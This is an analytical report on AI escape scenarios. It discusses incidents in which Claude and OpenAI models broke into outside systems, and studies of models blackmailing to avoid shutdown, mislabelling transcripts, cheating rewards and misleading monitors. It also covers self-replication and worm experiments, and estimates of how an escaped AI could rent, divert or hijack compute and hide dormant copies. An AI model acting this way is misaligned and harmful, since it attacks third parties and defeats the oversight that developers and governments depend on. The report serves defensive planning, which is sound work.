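The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about the second chance, although no model is known to have taken its weights with it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had broken into the systems of real organisations, about one run in 23,500 (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Four of the six runs involved Opus 4.7 and the same target, and Anthropic counts them as one incident. The other two involved Mythos 5 and an internal research model, one each. The earliest run was in April, and Anthropic discovered all six in July.

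In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The first search had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts a separate report from the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access.

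The main model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was one of several research models that OpenAI never meant to release. On 20 September another OpenAI model reached the live internet from a training run that should have been offline. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Infobae reports that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

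| Developer | Model | Standing among the developer's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Unfinished version of a later release |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | Weaker than Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | At or near the top; Model 2 was slightly stronger by mid-July |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Roughly equal to Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI | Internal research model (July) | One of several not meant for release |
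| OpenAI | Model in training (September) | Apparently among the most capable |

Only Opus 4.7 was clearly a second-rank model when it escaped. At least three of the others were at or near the top of their developer's range, but none was clearly its developer's best model, let alone the best in the world. The record therefore supports a high chance that an escaped AI would be close to the frontier and a more modest chance that it would be the strongest in existence.

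The six incidents are a small and skewed sample. Most came from tests that developers run only on new models, and companies that searched their records less thoroughly may have missed other incidents. The sample may also be a poor guide to escapes in which a model takes its weights with it. Those would require more skill, so the strongest models would be more likely to manage them.

For most defenders, it would hardly matter whether the escaped AI was the strongest in existence or the third strongest. Mythos 5 was only 1.5 points behind Model 2 on Anthropic's index, and it would have outclassed nearly any model that an organisation outside the leading companies could run.

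OpenAI's pause also affected the defenders. At 14 points a year, 11 days without progress means a loss of about 0.4 points, or about 0.8 at twice that pace, which is too little to change the ranking for long. The pause reduced readiness more, because OpenAI stopped using its most capable models as agents for those 11 days. If another developer's model had escaped in that time, OpenAI would have had to lift the pause early or use weaker models to help. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, even though the training rewards had correctly penalised what it did.

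### The developer's own copy

The developer keeps the original weights and has far more hardware, so the escaped AI is at most tied for strongest on the day it gets out. If the developer could use its copies freely, each would do the work of one escaped copy (*r* would equal 1), and the defence would have the advantage because it could run more copies. Further training would then make the developer's version more capable than the escaped one.

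However, the developer's copies may share whatever fault led to the escape. The best evidence is Anthropic's study of its own incidents, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various moments in its break-in and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the targets were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful step in about 80% of runs. The fault was a stable tendency of the model, so a fresh copy would have it too.

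During the real incident, the internal research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. But when researchers restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs, so one copy's good behaviour is weak evidence of how another will behave. A developer running 1,000 copies would have to plan for some of them misbehaving.

How much this rules out depends on the kind of fault. In these cases, Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company had at first mainly blamed a misconfigured test and said that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. It later withdrew that strong claim about the models' beliefs, but still found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to conceal what they had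 done.

A model with those faults could still be useful for narrow jobs. In the large transcript search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter had picked out, and it found all four known incidents again. Mythos 5 judged evidence better when it wasn't in the middle of the task. Researchers showed fresh copies individual outputs that the original had seen during its break-in, without the surrounding history, and the fresh copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. That suggests giving the developer's copies small pieces of evidence to judge, one at a time, instead of sending them after the escaped AI as agents.

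Reading an escaped model's account of itself is riskier. Anthropic tested monitors that look for sabotage in a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. METR had a similar problem when it used AI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

An escape would be much worse if the model wanted to avoid human control, because its copies might share that aim and have a reason to help it. The incidents of 2026 provide no evidence of such a model, but Anthropic cited the uncertainty they created when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

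Being the strongest AI in existence is therefore slightly different from being stronger than any AI the defenders can use. Suppose that 24% of escapes involve the strongest model, and that in 70% of those the developer is afraid to use its own copies for the most important work. The escaped AI would then outclass the usable defenders in about 17% of escapes. The figure would be higher if rivals also refused to lend their unreleased models. The 70%, like the other figures, is illustrative.

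### Older, retrained and rival models

A developer that doesn't trust its best model can switch back to an earlier one immediately, but how much ability it loses varies a great deal. Switching from Model 2 to Mythos 5 would lose little, while switching from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 would undo a jump that Mowshowitz estimates at several release cycles. An older model also isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined from one production model to the next, but Mythos 5 was a bad exception. Going back one model from Mythos 5 might therefore help, but going back several might not.

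The kind of fault can matter more than the model's age. Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Mythos 5 largely ignored similar clues. Clear instructions about what it may touch might therefore make a model with Opus 4.7's fault usable.

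Retraining keeps most of the capability but takes time and may remove only part of the fault. In the simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the harmful behaviour in about 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning, though it could not identify a single root cause. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The true rate in a real network could be lower or higher. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and the 5.1 models about 12 weeks later, around the start of September. An emergency repair might be faster, but the developer would still need to test whether it had worked, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the original fault was.

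A model from another leading developer would not share a fault that came from one company's training run. If both companies are among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it would also be at most a few points less capable. It looks like the best first choice if its developer makes it available.

However, similar training can produce similar faults. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had earlier found models from across the industry misbehaving in staged scenarios, for example by blackmailing a user to avoid shutdown. In their newer experiments, frontier models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, but a model that mislabels transcripts would be a poor choice for reviewing an intruder's activity. Staff whom Axios interviewed described models at Anthropic and OpenAI that learn to cheat for rewards and models that mislead monitors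 about their reasoning (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*).

Two flawed models can still be useful together if they fail on different things. Suppose each model misses 30% of an intruder's actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action only 9% of the time, but if they have the same blind spot, both miss it 30% of the time and the second model adds nothing. Before turning to another company's model, defenders could check how much the two models' mistakes overlap by having both review the same recorded break-ins.

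## What hardware an escaped AI could run on

Running a frontier model probably takes dozens of expensive chips working together, and an AI that escaped with its weights would have to find those chips itself.

### What a large model needs

An AI chip works quickly only on numbers in its own memory, so the chips running a model need enough memory between them to hold all its parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights:

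memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in one or two bytes and can compress it to half a byte (four bits) with some loss of quality. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A standard server has eight, for a total of 640 GB.

The leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models. In a forum debate about escaped AI, one participant guessed that a frontier model's weights might take up 5 terabytes (5,000 GB) at four bits each, which implies 10 trillion parameters. At 640 GB of memory per server, the model would need about eight servers, or 64 chips. The participant estimated 8 to 12 servers.

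Twelve servers can run far more copies of an AI than eight can, because the copies can share one loaded set of weights. The first copy needs enough memory for the weights, but each further copy adds only the memory for what it has read and written so far. Suppose that is 10 GB. Eight servers have 120 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 12 copies, while twelve servers have 2,680 GB left, enough for 268. The number of chips per copy (*h*) falls from about 5 to about 0.4.

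The servers also have to exchange data quickly, because each would hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. Another participant estimated how fast a 10-terabyte version of the model would run on 20 servers. Each server would send on about 32 kilobytes for every token, the short piece of text a model produces in one step. A connection of 1 GB per second, which the participants considered normal for a data centre, could carry about 30,000 tokens a second, or perhaps 15,000 in practice. The chips would then run at 20–25% of their full speed. The participant called this borderline but probably workable, and slower connections would reduce the speed further.

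Power matters less at this scale. Eight H100 servers draw up to about 80 kilowatts, as much as 60 or 70 average American homes, and many office buildings could supply that. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw about 13 megawatts and be much harder to conceal.

### Smaller models

Smaller models need far less hardware. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The table shows how much memory some of them would need at four bits per parameter, and how many H100s they would need just to hold the weights.

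| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Google DeepMind) | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 118 GB | 2 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 358 billion | 179 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Frontier model in the forum example | 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 63 |

The smallest of these would also fit on a gaming card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months before.

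The real delay may be longer. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, and the tests it used mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and how much people like a model's answers, not performance on long tasks with tools. Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, will run on the same gaming card in roughly 18 months. Since the best open-weight models already trail the frontier by several months, models on that card would be about two years behind it.

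For both figures, Epoch compared old large models with new small ones that companies had trained in the meantime. The escaped AI's own weights would still take up 5 terabytes a year later. To run on gaming cards, it would have to train a small, less capable model to imitate it, or switch to an open-weight model, which the defenders could also download.

### The developer's own machines

An AI that stays on its developer's hardware pays nothing for chips that are already connected and powered. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, a thousandth of Anthropic's quarterly spending would be enough to rent between 18 and 28 sets of 64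 H100s for the whole quarter.

An AI may already have diverted computing power on a small scale. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) mentions a Chinese AI agent that secretly did so to mine cryptocurrency. An escaped AI could do the same and spend the money on hardware elsewhere.

The main limit on an AI running secretly on its developer's chips is that the developer can see how they are used. It can compare the work its staff requested with the work the chips did, though a thousandth of the total might pass for ordinary waste. Taking a larger share would delay somebody's training run and prompt questions. METR judged in early 2026 that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them robust. If an AI also corrupted the monitoring, the developer would unknowingly keep paying for its hardware, and the AI would have little reason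 to leave.

### Rented machines

An AI with money could rent chips much as a small company does. At the prices Air and colleagues give, the twelve-server example would cost $240 to $384 an hour, or roughly $175,000 to $280,000 a month. That is about $650 to $1,050 a month for each of its 268 copies. If the AI stole $10 million, it could rent ten such sets, running nearly 2,700 copies, for around four to six months. Renting 10,000 H100s, METR's 2024 threshold for a dangerous scale, would cost $220 million to $350 million a year.

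Earning the rent honestly might be harder than those figures suggest. A skilled freelancer can make $1,000 a month, and perhaps a frontier AI could too. But an escaped AI's customers could buy similar work from companies that sell such models legally, run them more efficiently and don't have to hide. The escaped AI would have to charge less than these companies or sell things they refuse to provide. Stealing the money would avoid this competition but attract investigators.

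The forum participants disagreed about whether anyone could stop the payments. One thought it would be hard to prevent an AI's crimes but fairly easy to stop it from buying computing power with the proceeds. Another replied that this would mean controlling everybody who buys or rents an eight-chip server. A third had rented three such servers the previous week without an identity check. This suggests that small orders would be hard to block, but three servers are less than half of what the 5-terabyte model needs. Spreading an order across several providers avoids attention, but it separates servers that need fast connections to each other.

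Chip availability is another limit. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026. When chips are scarce, a new customer may have to wait behind large companies or pay more.

Renting also puts the weights on somebody else's machine, and the provider is in a good position to discover them. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional offshoot of the *AI 2027* forecast, describes a cloud provider that notices several accounts making large purchases with cryptocurrency and running unusually memory-intensive work. Someone at the provider realises that the customer is an escaped AI, copies the weights and sells access to them instead of calling the authorities. A provider could just as well report the AI.

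### Hijacked machines

An escaped AI could hijack computers instead of renting them, but most computers on the internet can't run a useful model, even slowly. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable chips, and they expect the main bottleneck to be finding ones that are also vulnerable. Clusters that could run a frontier model are even rarer. Their chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and are in short supply, so the owners have good reason to watch for unauthorized use.

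Gaming computers are far more common, but a frontier model would run badly on them. Holding a 5-terabyte model would take 157 graphics cards with 32 GB of memory each. If the cards were in separate homes and each message between them took 30 milliseconds, each token would take 4.7 seconds to pass through all 157. A copy that needed 10,000 tokens to think through a problem would take about 13 hours. If one owner switched off a computer, the chain would stop until the AI found a replacement. Hijacked gaming computers are better suited to small models, because the same 157 cards could run 157 separate copies of one at normal speed.

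More people could notice an AI on hijacked machines than on rented ones, though each would see less of its activity. An owner may notice a slow computer or a higher electricity bill, and a company's security staff may notice large file transfers and unfamiliar programs using the chips. Air and colleagues note that AI companies move large models around all the time, so the same signs could look normal there. They also cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, while each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes.

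### Two experiments with self-copying AI

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could break into another machine and copy a model onto it. They explicitly told the agent to do this and gave it the target's address. They also made the target easy, with a single simple flaw, no defences and chips that could run the model. A run counted as a success if the copied model started up and answered requests.

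Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81%, not counting four runs in which it refused. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time.

Claude's success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, mostly because the newer model was better at moving and installing a large model. Hacking skill made little difference, since Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs and Opus 4.6 did so in 35. But Opus 4 copied the weights across in only 8 runs, compared with 35 for Opus 4.6, and it often failed to get the copied model working. An escaped AI would need to be able to move and install a large model wherever its hardware came from.

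The Claude models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy an open-weight Qwen model of about 119 GB instead. Qwen models copied themselves, with success rates of up to 33%. In one demonstration, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start and did not intervene, but they had set up all four machines beforehand.

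In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and other institutions built a self-spreading program controlled by an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, each with a common real-world weakness, the program spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

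When the program took over a machine with a suitable chip, it started another copy of the model there. Most of the machines it reached were too weak for this, so it installed only the surrounding software, which sent requests back to a machine that could run the model. The number of infected machines can therefore be much larger than the number of copies of the model running.

Neither experiment shows that a frontier-size model could spread in this way. The Qwen model that Claude copied was about a fortieth of the size of the 5-terabyte example and ran on two H100s instead of 64. Guan and colleagues say that frontier models need too much computing power for a program like theirs. Moving the file would also be a problem on a slow connection, because 5 terabytes take about 83 minutes to transfer at 1 GB per second but almost six days at 10 MB per second. The experiments also didn't test whether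 an AI could steal closely guarded weights, because the Qwen weights were public and already on the first machine.

They also don't show that an AI would try to spread without being told to. Both programs did what their designers built them to do. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about an AI getting out of control by itself (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

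Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was rapidly approaching a point where a rogue AI could copy itself to "thousands of computers" and nobody could shut it down. If the model fits on one chip, thousands of computers could mean thousands of running copies. But 6,400 hijacked H100s would run only 100 copies of the 5-terabyte model, and only if the chips came in well-connected groups. These barriers may weaken because small models are improving and more servers have suitable chips each year.

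### How large an escaped population could become

One participant in the forum debate argued that AIs of roughly human ability could survive outside human control even if the world tried together to remove them. Many chips are privately owned and untracked. An AI that split into dozens or hundreds of independent groups could survive the loss of many, much as insurgencies and criminal hacking networks have outlasted determined efforts to destroy them. But the participant did not expect such AIs to hold 5% of the world's AI chips or to compete with a well-funded company. Governments could keep them from getting most of the supply, and their position would worsen as manufacturers took more care over who received the newest chips. Another participant said that a larger population would be easier to detect.

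Ånestrand's scenario has much larger numbers. The first wave of rogue AIs appears in mid-2026, after a company releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. In a comment, Ånestrand put the maximum at a few million, because most of them switch to a stronger model that is very large.

Many of these would not count as escaped AIs in the sense used here. In the scenario, people deliberately launch most of the first wave, often with starting money. In November, 70% of the instances exist to earn income, usually for whoever launched them, and states supply another 20% for cyberwarfare. The forum participant had independent AIs in mind, which would have to find their own money.

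The two views are compatible for some model sizes. If each of the 100,000 instances ran on one chip, they would use 5% of the world's supply only if that supply were two million such chips, and it is many times larger. If they were frontier-size copies sharing weights as efficiently as in the twelve-server example, they would need about 36,000 chips. If each needed its own set of 64, they would need 6.4 million. The hardware required depends on the model's size and how many copies share each set of chips, as well as on the number of instances.

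The million instances of early 2027 look much harder to sustain. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, an older chip that can run a 27-billion-parameter model, at $1 to $2 an hour. Renting a million of them would cost about $9 billion to $18 billion a year, or 22–44% of Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Unless they got some of the hardware for free, the AIs and the people behind them would have to bring in that much every year while governments tried to cut off their payments. Larger models would usually cost more to run.

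Events in 2026 have partly matched the scenario, but not its scale. Ånestrand expected a model to be able to replicate itself in early 2026, and an open-weight model to be able to do so about six months later. By May, small open-weight models could copy themselves between machines under Palisade's easy conditions. But by early December, nobody had publicly identified a population anywhere near 100,000, and no frontier model was known to have escaped with its weights.

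In September, volunteers were searching the web for sites that AI agents had used to communicate without permission, and researchers had added ten previously undisclosed sites to their report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most finds consisted of a handful of posts and that outsiders had not confirmed many of them. The posts didn't show who was running the agents, so they are not evidence that an AI had its own hardware.

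Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both that report and the original *AI 2027* forecast, nevertheless told Axios that events were ahead of his schedule: "We undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early." He was referring to the agents' behavior, which by 2026 was ahead of the forecast. The growth of a self-supporting population, however, seems to be well behind Ånestrand's dates.

A hidden population of escaped AIs could still exist. One forum commenter estimated a 30% chance that AIs were already supporting and copying themselves, but expected any such models to be fairly small. A few hundred small models on scattered machines might well go unnoticed, but a hundred thousand, most of them trying to make money, would leave behind customers, victims and unpaid hosting bills, and someone would probably have traced many of them by now.

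## How much computing power the defenders hold and could use

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were already running. An escaped AI would have to rent, steal or divert its hardware from this stock. The rest would stay with people who could, in principle, use it against the AI.

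### The world total

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each type can perform per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

The stock has grown a great deal since 2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the peak computing power of all AI chips sold rose 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Suppose that this pace continued and that owners still needed about three months to get new chips running. The chips running in early December 2026 would then be those sold by early September:

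20 million × 2.6^(8/12) ≈ 38 million

This is an extrapolation, but growth has been fairly steady. The computing power that manufacturers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly 22,000 a day, more than twice the 10,000 that METR treated as a dangerous scale for escaped AI.

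H100 equivalents don't account for memory or the connections between chips, so Epoch has a second index for agent work. In this index, each request comes with 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in the year that peak speed grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak speed, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the study. For the same peak speed, Blackwell chips could therefore run about 2.7 times as many agents as other chips (73 ÷ 27). An escaped AI limited to older machines would be further behind than a count in H100 equivalents suggests. However, the index is a calculation, and when Epoch checked it with Kimi K3, a Blackwell chip delivered about half the predicted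 output.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google had the most.

The companies that build the leading models rent most of their hardware. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and get the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the total then running. Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's chips. Much of the remaining hardware served other cloud customers or ran products such as advertising and content recommendations.

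The table breaks down the estimated 38 million by location. The American and Chinese shares are Epoch's figures for all computing power supplied since 2022, and the European share comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

| Location | Share | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 27 million |
| China | about 10% | 3.8 million |
| Europe | about 5% | 1.9 million |
| Elsewhere | about 13% | 5 million |

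The think tank IFP puts the American share slightly higher, at roughly 75%. The largest sites are also American. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

An escaped population at METR's threshold would be tiny by comparison:

38,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3,800 to 1

If 100,000 escaped instances each had one H100, the defenders would still have 380 times as much computing power. A single data centre could have more than either population of escaped instances. The largest in September 2024 had 100,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months, which implies well over a million by late 2026.

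### From the total to what defenders could use

Most of these chips are already in use. Demand for tokens appears to be growing about ten times a year and supply only three to four times, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If both trends continued, demand per unit of capacity would roughly triple every year. Large American cloud companies already say a chip shortage significantly limits their business, according to IFP. To free many chips for defence, they would have to cut off paying customers, perhaps including hospitals and security firms that use AI to protect themselves.

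Even busy data centres have some spare computing power. Epoch AI says that large AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* guesses that 40–70% of China's deployed inference chips are working at a given moment, but only 10–30% of the country's whole stock, since many chips are in reserve, in transit or between training runs. A developer can also free up computing power by stopping its own training experiments, as OpenAI did during its September pause, without breaking a contract with a customer.

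Before defenders can free up chips, someone has to notice the escape and decide what to do. OpenAI took 11 days to detect suspicious activity in July, and a government might then struggle to work out what it was facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, a policy research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. Players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

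The players wanted very different responses depending on who was to blame. If China was to blame, they favoured a forceful response that would also head off Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. It is very hard to combine a forceful response against China with rapid cooperation, so if the defenders wrongly blamed China in the first week, they could lose a partner they needed in the second.

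While the culprit was unknown, the players looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They said the United States had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, and many noted that the people who could do it mostly work for private companies.

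The exercise probably made attribution too easy, because the organisers revealed the answer after a week. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts, so the results are a better guide to what a response would need than to what a real government would choose.

Split ownership would slow the response further. The companies compete with one another, and the developer with the best model for the job may not own the machines it runs on. The US government could try to organise them, but it has little capacity of its own. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) attributes the government's limited ability to use the most powerful models in defence to slow procurement and a lack of computing infrastructure. China's chips would help only if the two governments cooperated, and each would want to know what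 the other was really doing with its hardware.

If a developer no longer trusted its own copies of a model after an escape, defenders could still use the chips that ran them. The large cloud companies already host models from several developers, including open-weight ones, and could switch machines from a suspect model to another. They would lose some time adapting software to different chips, and the replacement might be weaker or refuse the work, as commercial models did for Hugging Face.

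Multiplying the shares that remain after each deduction gives the usable computing power. In the table, the 38 million and the American share come from data, while the other percentages are illustrative. All three cases assume that no other country contributes.

| | Slow and divided | Middle case | Fast and united |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in the United States | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Owned by companies that take part | 20% | 50% | 90% |
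| Freed from other work | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Able to run a trusted model | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| **Usable H100 equivalents** | **55,000** | **820,000** | **8.9 million** |
| Ratio to 10,000 escaped chips | 5.5 to 1 | 82 to 1 | 890 to 1 |
| Ratio to 100,000 escaped chips | 0.55 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 | 89 to 1 |

In the middle case, the defenders use about 2% of the world's chips and outnumber the smaller escaped population by 82 to 1. In the slow case, the larger escaped population has nearly twice as many chips as the defenders use, even though the defenders and their allies own almost all the world's chips.

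In an emergency, owners could free a larger share of their computing power within days, because they can pause training and postpone less urgent jobs without anyone else's approval. Companies could join the effort almost as fast if they had already agreed on who decides, who pays and which models to use. Without such an agreement, their lawyers might take longer to negotiate one than the escaped AI would take to spread. If a model is suspect, defenders can switch to another developer's much faster than they can establish that the first is safe. New hardware would help little at first, because installing chips and getting them running can take weeks or months even after delivery. Cooperation with China would be the hardest to speed up, because both governments would have to accept the same account of what happened.

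### Keeping hardware out of the escaped AI's hands

Defenders can also improve the ratio by shrinking the escaped population. In the middle case, taking away 9,000 of its 10,000 chips would raise the ratio from 82 to 820.

Cloud companies could start by checking who their customers are and what large or unusual orders are for. ChinaTalk recommends such "know your customer" rules, though its reason is that the US government cannot tell how much American hardware Chinese companies use. The amount may be large. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, according to Epoch figures quoted in the newsletter post *Weekly*. ChinaTalk's estimate from spring 2026, which includes both, is about 2.8 million.

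A few months of growth would explain part of the difference, and ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within an order of magnitude. Still, smuggling and foreign rental could easily account for a million H100 equivalents, or 100 times METR's threshold. The buyers were companies with money, staff and legal identities. An escaped AI would find it harder to smuggle or rent chips, unless it hired or deceived people who had those things.

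Governments could also track chips by requiring sellers to report shipments, owners to account for what they hold and manufacturers to build in features that reveal a chip's location. Large clusters are already fairly easy to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to cover an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites. Small clusters are harder to find. The 64 H100s that could run a 5-terabyte frontier model are about one 600,000th of the world total. Tracking would therefore do more to stop an escaped population from growing large than to find its first few copies.

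Once defenders locate suspect machines, they can disconnect them or cut their power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts such measures into three classes. The mildest class includes closer monitoring, isolating particular machines and using other AI systems against the escaped one. The second includes shutting down parts of networks and denying the AI computing infrastructure. The third extends to critical infrastructure such as electricity, with defenders accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

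Gruetzemacher argues that people should authorise each escalation against an AI that is deliberately resisting them, because it will adapt to what they do. For accidents, such as large numbers of agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. Companies and governments can install these in advance without much political difficulty. Many cases might look like accidents at first, so an automatic cut-off could give people time to work out whether an AI was deliberately resisting them.

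A broad shutdown would also take computing power from the defenders. Suppose that the escaped AI is using 10,000 chips somewhere in a group of data centres with a million, and nobody can tell which. Switching everything off would take 99 chips from legitimate users for each one it took from the AI. With 38 million chips in the world, the defenders could accept that loss if it removed every copy of the AI, though the data centres' customers might not. But the weights would survive on any disk that held a copy. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the restrictions ended, so defenders would need to find and delete those copies before they switched the machines back on.

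### RAND's options for a worldwide escape

If those measures failed, a dangerous AI might be running in many countries at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers three responses that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out quickly by itself: shutting down the internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses and deploying AI tools. The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better than a pulse whenever the targets are known.

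A global internet shutdown could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer judges that a shutdown would be extremely difficult and unlikely to work fully, because the internet has many alternative routes. The easiest target may be the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since 9 of the 12 organisations that operate them have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

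Nuclear weapons detonated high above the ground produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Large computing facilities might be shielded well enough to survive while the power grid failed, and other nuclear states could mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that this approach may not be viable.

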